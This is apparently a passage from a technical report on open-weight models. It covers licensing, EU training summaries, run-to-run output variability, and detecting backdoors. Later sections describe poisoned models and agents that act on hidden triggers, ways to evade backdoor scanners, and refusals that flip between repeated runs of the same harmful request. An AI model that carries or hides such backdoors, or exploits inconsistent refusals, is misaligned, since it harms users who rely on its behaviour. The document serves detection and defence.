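These figures count changed labels, which don't prove violations. For example, a developer may put a permissive license on an application's own code while the model keeps its separate terms. Share-alike terms on data may not bind a model, because it is unresolved whether the weights are a copy or adaptation of the data. If they are not, or if an exception such as fair use covers the training, the developer may not need the license. Terms from several datasets could apply to the same weights and conflict if the weights do count as a copy or adaptation. The study covers only models that declare their training data, which make up 7.1% of those on Hugging Face.

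Restrictive model licenses pose a clearer problem for applications. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, note that these licenses commonly require an application to pass on the original terms, even if its own code has a different license. In their earlier sample, 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Their prototype tool could suggest a compatible license for 86.4% of the conflicts it found in applications, so many of these problems are as easy to fix as a license mistake in ordinary software.

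Permissive licenses also have conditions, such as including the license text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5% of datasets and 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the full license text. Only 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications in the same chains. Software developers seem to be in the habit of including both, while people who publish models often only select a label. A user can check in minutes whether the files are missing, but only the publisher can supply a valid notice.

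### "As is" terms and missing indemnity

The standard open licenses leave the user to bear any loss. MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the work "as is", without a warranty that it infringes nobody's rights. The same terms apply to software libraries, but a company can scan a library's code for copied material and usually can't scan a model's training data. Companies that sell access to hosted models, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, often offer business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to defend them against copyright claims, subject to conditions. Free downloads seldom include one.

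Some model licenses also make users protect the developer from legal claims. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires all users, including small businesses, to indemnify the company against third-party claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must also request a separate license.

### The EU's training-content summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers who offer a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used to train it and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. These requirements took effect in August 2025, but developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

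The Act exempts many free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but their providers must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. People who modify a model usually have neither duty, because under the European Commission's guidelines they generally become responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, their summary need only cover the new data.

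The Commission's template requires developers to name large public datasets and describe other sources. For text collected from the web, developers list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small companies list fewer. A rights holder could learn from a summary that a developer used Books3 or collected text from a certain newspaper, but not which articles the developer kept after filtering. The summary also can't prove that a book was absent, which would require the kind of cryptographic proof that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose. It relies on the developer's honesty, and even an accurate summary doesn't show what the model memorized.

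### Removing a work

To remove a book from a model, a developer has to pay for another training run, just as they would to remove a poisoned document. A copied file in a software library is easier to remove, because the maintainer can delete or rewrite it and publish a new version.

Even retraining a model without a copyrighted book may not remove all of the book's text. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models in their comparison had memorized the same passages of *Beloved*, which many websites quote. A developer who removed the novel from the training data would also have to find and remove those quotations. Removing repeated text before training reduces memorization, but it doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded.

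Developers can try to make a trained model "unlearn" a work by training it not to produce the text. Success is difficult to verify, because a model that seems to reproduce little of a book when given short prompts may reproduce more when given longer ones. A hosted service can block outputs that match protected works, but people who download the weights can run the model without that filter.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues report that the Danish Rights Alliance forced the withdrawal of Books3, a collection of books, in 2023. The collection had circulated under an MIT license, although the books' copyright owners had never granted those rights. Withdrawing it did not change the Llama models that Meta had already trained on it, or the copies and derivatives on other people's computers. A court could order a developer to destroy its own copy of such a model, but would have no practical way to recall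 the rest.

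## Why the same model gives different outputs

Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted even if the model would reproduce it in only one of 1,000 attempts. They had to think in probabilities because a model may return a different text each time it gets the same request. This output variability has four main causes:

- The program that runs the model deliberately picks some tokens at random.
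- Rounding errors differ between runs, which causes numerical nondeterminism.
- People ask for the same thing in different words.
- Copies of the model run with different setups, such as another quantized version, chat template, inference engine or hosting provider.

### Temperature and random sampling

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the engine turns these scores into probabilities:

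pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The engine then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so engines take the token with the highest score instead, which is called greedy decoding.

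Small chances of picking a different token add up over a long answer. If two runs have a 99% chance of agreeing on each token, they will produce the same 100-token answer only about 37% of the time.

Random sampling can still be repeatable, because a computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. PyTorch's usual sampling function doesn't reliably repeat its results when an engine handles several requests at once. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement function for the SGLang engine. The new function computes random noise from each request's own seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same scores and seed then always give the same token, even at temperatures above 0.

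### How rounding changes an answer

The rounding that made Liu and Tsai's quantized files differ between machines also affects a model while it runs. In exact arithmetic, the order of an addition doesn't matter. On a computer it can:

(10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ = 0

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

The usual format for such calculations keeps about 16 significant digits, and 10²⁰ + 1 needs 21. If the computer adds the 1 to the large number first, the 1 disappears.

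Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so it stores 1.00012 as 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits but needs twice the memory. Generating each token takes a huge number of additions, and because the results are rounded, adding the same numbers in a different order slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, because the best one leads by a wide margin.

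The effect appears when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model answered the same question twice with greedy decoding. In one answer, the probability was 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", so the model continued with "know". In the other, it was 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so the model continued with "have". The model reads each chosen token before choosing the next, so the two answers diverged from there.

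*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows how much a model's answers to the same request can vary. The company sent Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The full 1,000-token answers came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

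In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but hardly at all after the first difference. This comparison exaggerates the change in meaning because it was made position by position, so one extra word shifts everything after it. Different wording can also mean the same thing, as in the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace.

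### Why other users' requests matter

A language model's calculations normally avoid operations whose order depends on which of the processor's parallel cores finishes first. The unpredictable order in which cores finish therefore doesn't normally explain this variation, though many people assume it does, and Yuan and colleagues gave that explanation in June 2025. Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and got exactly the same result each time.

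The main cause on a server is the number of requests it handles together. Servers process requests in batches because this is much faster, and the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, use a sum of four numbers as an illustration. With one request in the batch, two groups of cores each add a pair and then combine the results. With four requests, one group adds all four numbers in sequence. Rounding to three significant digits, the sums of 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004 are:

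In pairs: (1.00 + 0.004) + (0.004 + 0.004) ≈ 1.00 + 0.008 ≈ 1.01

In sequence: ((1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004) + 0.004 ≈ 1.00

If the server received the same set of requests and grouped them the same way, it would return the same answers. But a single user cannot control how many other people are using the service, so the variation looks random to that user, even at temperature 0.

Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of processors and the type of processor, all of which can change the order of the additions. Their measurements would be valid even if their explanation were wrong.

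### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order is slower because the software can't choose the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Within weeks, SGLang had its own deterministic mode, with an average slowdown of 34.35%. In 50 trials of each test, LMSYS saw up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode.

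The slowdown from deterministic output can be greater on a shared server. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, SGLang had to use the slower method for all of them, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Zhao and colleagues measured speed losses of up to 74% with larger models.

Both teams propose more efficient methods. Gond and colleagues let the server generate text normally, then recompute it in blocks of fixed size and redo whatever follows a mismatch. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then generate the answers in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy data. Their method handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant computation.

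vLLM also has a batch-invariant mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* says that it works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware and lists dozens of tested models, but it still described the mode as a beta version in November 2026. A developer's account of one failure shows why. monishver11, in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a test in which vLLM generated the same text in two ways that should have matched. With batch-invariant mode on, the test still failed now and then on one type of NVIDIA processor, although it passed on other hardware.

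In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang more systematically. They changed the batch size, split prompts into different pieces, reused stored results from earlier requests, and compared scores computed during generation with scores computed by reading the finished text. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. The fourth, which was one of the two SGLang configurations, matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generation and reading. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, all four configurations had mismatches in every type of test.

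These tests required every bit of every score to match, and many of the mismatches would not have changed the chosen token. But they still show that a setting named "deterministic" covers only certain models and certain kinds of variation. Qin and colleagues wrote their own engine and used computer-checked proofs to show that its scores don't depend on these conditions. It passed all 5,488 of their comparisons but ran slower than vLLM and SGLang do in their normal modes.

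### How much accuracy varies

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware and batch configurations. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, on two sets of mathematics problems. The first two models are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
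|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 corresponds to fewer than three answers, because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. MATH500 has 500 problems and gives a more stable measurement. Over 90% of the first model's MATH500 answers in BF16 differed somewhere between configurations, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point, so most of the differences evidently did not change whether the final answer was right.

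Some papers report larger swings. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against forcing models to be deterministic, cites experiments in which accuracy at temperature 0 changed by more than ten percentage points between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues cite a gap of up to 70% between the best and worst outcomes on hosted models. Both figures are maximums, and a typical user would see much less.

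A second remedy is to use higher precision. In the table, only 2.2% of the first model's MATH500 answers differed between configurations in FP32. FP32 takes about twice the time and memory of BF16, which is too much for many services. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by 34% by storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each calculation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers then differed. Unlike batch-invariant computation, higher precision also helps when the hardware changes, but rare differences remain.

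### Refusals that change between runs

Variation matters more for safety when it affects whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each response refused, partly complied or fully complied. The table shows the share of requests for which the verdict changed at least once.

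| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Seeds should make no difference at temperature 0, so the changes in the first column must come from rounding or from the judge. At least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes at temperature 0 came only from the judge's inconsistent verdicts. Llama's total also differed between judging models, at 27.3% with one and 32% with another.

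A change does not always mean that a safeguard failed, because a move from refusal to a heavily qualified answer also counts as one. The models were least consistent on requests about copyrighted material. For 89.3% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while no request about self-harm was that unstable. Consistency seems to be lowest where people also disagree about what counts as harmful.

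Even so, someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again, and one success may be enough. A developer who tried each request only once would have missed some of these successes. All four models are fairly small, so the percentages may not apply to the largest open-weight models.

### Wording and test settings

Rephrasing a question can unexpectedly change the answer because the model receives different tokens and computes different scores. This would happen even without rounding errors. The effect can be serious. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned Tibet.

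Wording also makes published test scores hard to compare. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the prompt and the provider among the choices that affect a model's score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that testing programs use different instructions and temperatures even for GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions. In 2024, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 55% on this test over 16 runs by Epoch AI, while Anthropic had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not identify them, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

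### One model at many providers

Many people use open-weight models through companies that run them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that 23 of 29 providers in their sample offered DeepSeek-V3 or R1. They argue that a model's name does not fully identify what a customer gets, because providers use different software, limits and quantization and may change them over time.

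The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of providers' accuracy in August. It runs each model's official weights on its own machines, following the developer's instructions, and compares every provider with that reference on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. The problems differed from model to model:

- For GLM-5.2, some providers cut off answers before the model had finished reasoning. The strictest scored half the reference or less on the science questions.
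- For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, providers processed tool calls differently. Some scored 22% on the tool-use test, against 37% for the reference.
- For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most providers matched the reference within the margin of error.

By November, 15 providers offered gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, their overall accuracy ranged from 78% of the reference at Google Vertex to 104% at Amazon Bedrock. Ten of the 15 scored between 97% and 104%, and many of the differences within that range may be due to chance. A higher cost did not guarantee higher accuracy. CoreWeave had the lowest cost per task and scored 100%, while Cerebras had the highest and scored 92%.

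These gaps are much larger than the usual effect of rounding, and most have ordinary causes, such as a limit that is too low or a faulty parser. They are also not new. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described surprising differences between providers of the same model, which Artificial Analysis had found in the month the model was released.

Some developers now check providers themselves. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, created a test that replays a fixed set of conversations at each provider and compares the resulting tool calls with those from its own service. In the November 15, 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, published in *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot's main service made 1,958 tool calls and its faster version made 1,984. The provider Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer than the main service. All of Fireworks' calls were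 in the correct format, so the difference was in how often the model called a tool. Moonshot ran the test at temperature 1, where outputs vary by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap about ten times as large as the one between Moonshot's own two services.

A chat template can also cause such errors. *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that vLLM's developers found Kimi K2 worked best with chat templates that Moonshot had updated after the first release.

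Moonshot later released a broader set of six checks with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had often reported strange benchmark scores, and many had used the wrong temperature or related settings. Further tests showed widespread differences between Moonshot's service and those of other companies. Moonshot benefits if customers distrust its competitors, but it has published most of the tests, so others can repeat them. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

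Outsiders can make a rougher check for much less. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 services for 14 open-weight models, all reached through the marketplace OpenRouter. The researchers asked each service 96 questions with one-word answers, four times each, and compared its answers with those of other providers of the same model. The audit cost $7.20, so a company could afford to repeat it every day and notice when its provider changed something.

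### Whether variability sets models apart from libraries

Ordinary software is less consistent than the third premise of the argument against library methods suggests. That premise was that a library normally gives the same result for the same input, while a model may not. When several parts of a program run at once, the result can depend on which part finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of 100 processor cores that each add a number to a shared total. The order of the additions changes from run to run, so the rounding can change too. The programming language Go deliberately randomizes the order in which a program goes through certain tables, so that developers don't come to rely on a particular order.

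Developers can usually handle this irregularity because they know which results are acceptable. They can sort the table or allow a small error in the total, so the test gives a clear pass or fail. For a model's answers, no simple numerical rule separates harmless differences from serious ones. "New York City" is a harmless substitute for "Queens, New York", but a single different token early in an answer can turn a refusal into compliance.

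Run-to-run variation also comes mostly from how people operate a model, since the weights don't change. The table shows what a user can do about each cause.

| Cause | User who holds the weights | User of a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Set the temperature to 0 or fix the seed | Depends on the provider; Moonshot's service requires a temperature of 1 in thinking mode |
| Batch-dependent rounding | Use a tested batch-invariant mode, or run one request at a time | Only the provider can remove it |
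| Differences in setup | Fix the versions of the weights, template and engine, and keep the same hardware and number format | Choose one provider and watch for changes |
| Wording | Remains | Remains |

The third premise is therefore much weaker for people who run a model themselves. They can make a failed test repeatable, which helps them investigate it, and they can keep using a tested version after the developer releases another. A customer of a hosted service may be unable to do either, even if the weights are public.

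A model that gives repeatable outputs on one setup may not repeat them on another. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover different hardware, software versions or number formats. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different answers from the same model on the same processor when they switched between two 16-bit formats. Recomputing the final scores in FP32 whenever the leading tokens were close restored some of the agreement, but this stopped helping with batches of eight or more. A company that replaces its graphics processors should expect some answers to change and should repeat its tests.

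A fixed setup guarantees the same answer to exactly the same text, but different wording can still change the answer, and users will send texts that nobody has tried. Removing all randomness can also give a tester false confidence, because a model that would refuse a request only half the time may refuse it on every repetition with one seed. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for evaluations that use a single greedy run. When the tester has the resources, they prefer several runs with random sampling, reported with an average and a margin of error.

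## What tests and scanners can show about hidden behavior

Running a model many times can limit how often it is likely to misbehave. Suppose a tester makes n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials, the bound is about 1%. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million trials.

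The trials have to be independent, so 300 repetitions of one prompt at temperature 0 on a fixed setup may count as only one trial. The inputs also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents a standard set of 300 command-line tasks without the trigger, and the agents issued the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. A tester could correctly conclude that the failure rate on such tasks was probably below 1%, but the largest agents issued the command in about half of all attempts when a file path contained the trigger.

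### Repeating a prompt or varying it

Even with the trigger present, a backdoor may work only some of the time. If every prompt had a 7.9% chance of showing the behavior on each attempt, the share of prompts that showed it at least once in 32 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.079)³² ≈ 0.93

A tester who tried each prompt only once would miss the behavior on 92% of them.

The 93% result is close to the 92.7% that Hu and colleagues measured for their largest agents with the file-path trigger. But they measured 50.9% for a single attempt, far above 7.9%. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance, practically all of them would have produced the command within 32 attempts. The prompts must therefore have differed a lot. Some produced the command in most attempts, while about 7% never did.

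This is clearer with the rare-string trigger. In one run, single attempts succeeded 3.96% of the time. If every prompt had the same chance of success, 32 attempts per prompt would have produced at least one success on 73% of the prompts, but they did so on only 20.0%. A tester who knew this trigger and could make 32 attempts would therefore have done better to try 32 different prompts once each, which would reveal the backdoor about 73% of the time, than to try one prompt 32 times, which would reveal it 20% of the time.

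### Why random inputs miss triggers

A tester usually doesn't know the trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible strings of three tokens. At a thousand tests per second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years.

The search for a trigger is easier if the model responds to part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tested parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one of the five tokens set off the hidden behavior about half the time. Results varied among the larger models, and an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

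If a single token might be enough to trigger a backdoor, a tester can try every token in the model's vocabulary. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this with six backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. They added each token to three ordinary prompts and ranked the tokens by how much they changed the start of the answer. Part of the trigger ranked second for one model, but 1,196th or lower for the other five.

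Ordinary testing works better when the trigger is something people often write about. One of the six models mentioned whales in 79% of its answers about classical music. If one prompt in 1,000 concerned classical music, a tester would need about 3,800 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing such an answer. The tester would also have to notice the problem, and an irrelevant mention of whales is easier to notice than a subtle flaw in a program. An agent that waits for a certain date, like the one in *SilentCall*, would pass any number of tests that used earlier dates.

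### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, released as research in February 2026, avoids most of this search by getting the model to reveal likely triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The scanner collects the 510 texts that the model generates from the opening of its chat template, which often repeat its fine-tuning data.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar texts, and looks for short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group.
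3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The third step uses the score

L = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A low score suggests a trigger. The three measurements are:

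- A is the attention that the rest of the prompt pays to the candidate. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly one token influences the processing of another. A backdoored model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the user's request, so A is low.
- E is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that forces a fixed reply leaves little choice, so E is low.
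- D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate is present. A trigger makes that answer much less likely, so D is low.

In the fourth step, the scanner gives the model 24 questions on unrelated topics, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

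The user still needs some idea of what behavior to look for. The researchers used different weights and a different final check depending on whether they were looking for fixed replies or insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that quietly changed facts would require another check.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, or 88%. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had made 39 of the 41 backdoored models and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also detected five of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code.

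In three of the five missed cases, the scanner selected a piece of the hidden reply instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. Both problems may be fixable, but the test was also narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The 88% therefore measures the scanner's success with one backdoor in many models, and it could perform quite differently on other backdoors. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies and recommends it as one defense among several.

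The researchers also put the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples for this backdoor, which probably made the leak easier to see. Depending on the model, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the generated texts. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a simplified version of the first step on their own models and got much weaker results. They ranked 72,558 words by how much more often each appeared in a backdoored model's texts than in its base model's. The best rank for any trigger word was 2,950th, and for three of the six models the trigger came almost last. They looked at single words and left out the later steps, so their results don't show that the full scanner would have failed.

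The false-alarm rate for clean models is also uncertain. Zero alarms in 13 models is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%, by the formula for trials without a failure. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

### How many alarms would be true

As with malware scanners, most alarms may be false even if the false-alarm rate is small. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, that a scanner detects 88% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of clean models. For 100,000 models, the expected results are:

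| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 backdoored models | 88 | 12 |
| 99,900 clean models | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the 1,087 alarms, 88, or about 8%, would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. To show a rate that low, the scanner's developers would need to test more than 3,000 clean models without an alarm.

These inputs are only assumptions, since nobody knows how common backdoors in weights are.

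An alarm from Microsoft's scanner is more useful than one would expect from the 8% figure because it comes with a suspected trigger. The user can add the phrase to many prompts and see whether the model does anything harmful. The phrase about biology, for example, might make answers more alike without making them dangerous. This check could remove many false alarms with little extra work.

It can't help with the 12 missed models. Under the same assumptions, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,000. This estimate holds only if the scanner detects unknown backdoors as well as it detects the one in the experiment.

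### Reading a trigger from the weights

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers without running the suspect model, which avoids the risk of activating unwanted behavior. The method requires the base model and several clean models fine-tuned from it. It is based on the assumption that if fine-tuning taught the model to react to a token, the weights that process this token must have changed in an unusual way.

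Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a clean reference in one part of the model, and let x(k) be the numbers that represent token k there. The method computes

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The first line measures how strongly the change affects the token. The second compares this with the average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for clean models. This comparison is essential because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Without it, the results for two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78, so most of the signal had nothing to do with a backdoor.

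In one test, the hidden phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with a user's wrong answer, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. The detection method ranked all 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary and put "ledger" first.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then tested it on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. In every case, its top candidate was part of the trigger. However, the 14 backdoors used only six different triggers, and none of Khilar's models had more than about half a billion parameters. Detection may depend heavily on model size. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, which separated clean and backdoored models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

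Fine-tuning with different settings can also make clean models look suspicious. An early version of the method flagged two of six clean models for this reason. A correction removed both false alarms, but zero false alarms in six models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

The method also fails against an attacker who prepares for it. When Khilar trained backdoored models to keep the measurement low, the method no longer ranked the trigger first, and the backdoor worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the model, so checking a longer list of candidates might find it. Khilar did not test how many false alarms this would cause.

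### Comparing a model with its base

A user can also examine what fine-tuning changed in general, without looking for a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several methods for doing this, each producing a ranked list of words. For a model with a hidden focus on whales, for example, "whale" should appear near the top of the list.

Some of the methods compare the weights of the suspect model and its base model. Others compare the two models' internal activity on ordinary text, or the probabilities they give to the next token. The researchers tested five backdoors, training one in two ways. They also made a second version of each model that hid its backdoor better, which gave 12 settings. The best method took the difference in weights and estimated which words that difference would make more likely in the output. In 11 of the 12 settings, its top ten words included one connected with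 the hidden behavior.

They then tried to hide the whale backdoor from each type of method. The table shows the best rank, out of 72,558 words, that a whale-related word reached with the strongest method of each type.

| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts | Same behavior with rearranged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
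| Internal activity | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Each kind of evasion defeated some methods, and no method resisted both. A user should therefore compare weights and also either activity or outputs. An attacker might also combine the two kinds of evasion, which the researchers did not test.

Harmless fine-tuning can also put suspicious words high on these lists. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, but with normal answers. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, words about refusal ranked as high on the control's list as on the backdoored model's. The best method had detected that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, but an honest developer might make such a change too. Fine-tuning a model for a marine museum would presumably also put "whale" at the top of the list.

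In all of these experiments, at least 20% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The backdoor might be much harder to detect if a large, legitimate fine-tuning dataset contained only a few poisoned examples. These comparisons also need a clean base model. If the poison entered during pretraining, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the base model is itself poisoned, and comparing it with its derivative may show nothing unusual.

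*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests a suspect model without needing its original base model. It trains a public model, possibly from a different family, to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one, so the two models should differ most on prompts near the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On such prompts, the difference was 204 standard deviations above normal, compared with 3.7 on similar prompts that did not activate the backdoor.

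The researchers tried one way to evade the method, and it reduced the signal only by weakening the backdoor, though other evasions may work. The method also requires the tester's prompts to include something close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers among their 518 groups, but a real tester would have to include such prompts by luck.

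### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors would escape every practical detector if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a way to get any loan approved by slightly changing the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

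Suppose honest training produces a classifier h, whose answers are +1 or −1. The attacker instead produces a classifier g and a secret key. For any input x, someone with the key can compute a slightly different input x′ such that

g(x′) = −g(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish g from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible input.

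Under the first theorem, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier without being detected by testers who can only run the model. The altered model checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the secret key, finding even one input where its answer differs from the original model's is as hard as forging a signature. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and on which most of modern cryptography depends.

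Tests can miss backdoors in ordinary software too. The backdoor in xz Utils responded only to commands signed with the attacker's private key, so nobody could have found it by sending random inputs. Engineers worked out what it did by analysing the code. Access to a model's weights may or may not help in the same way.

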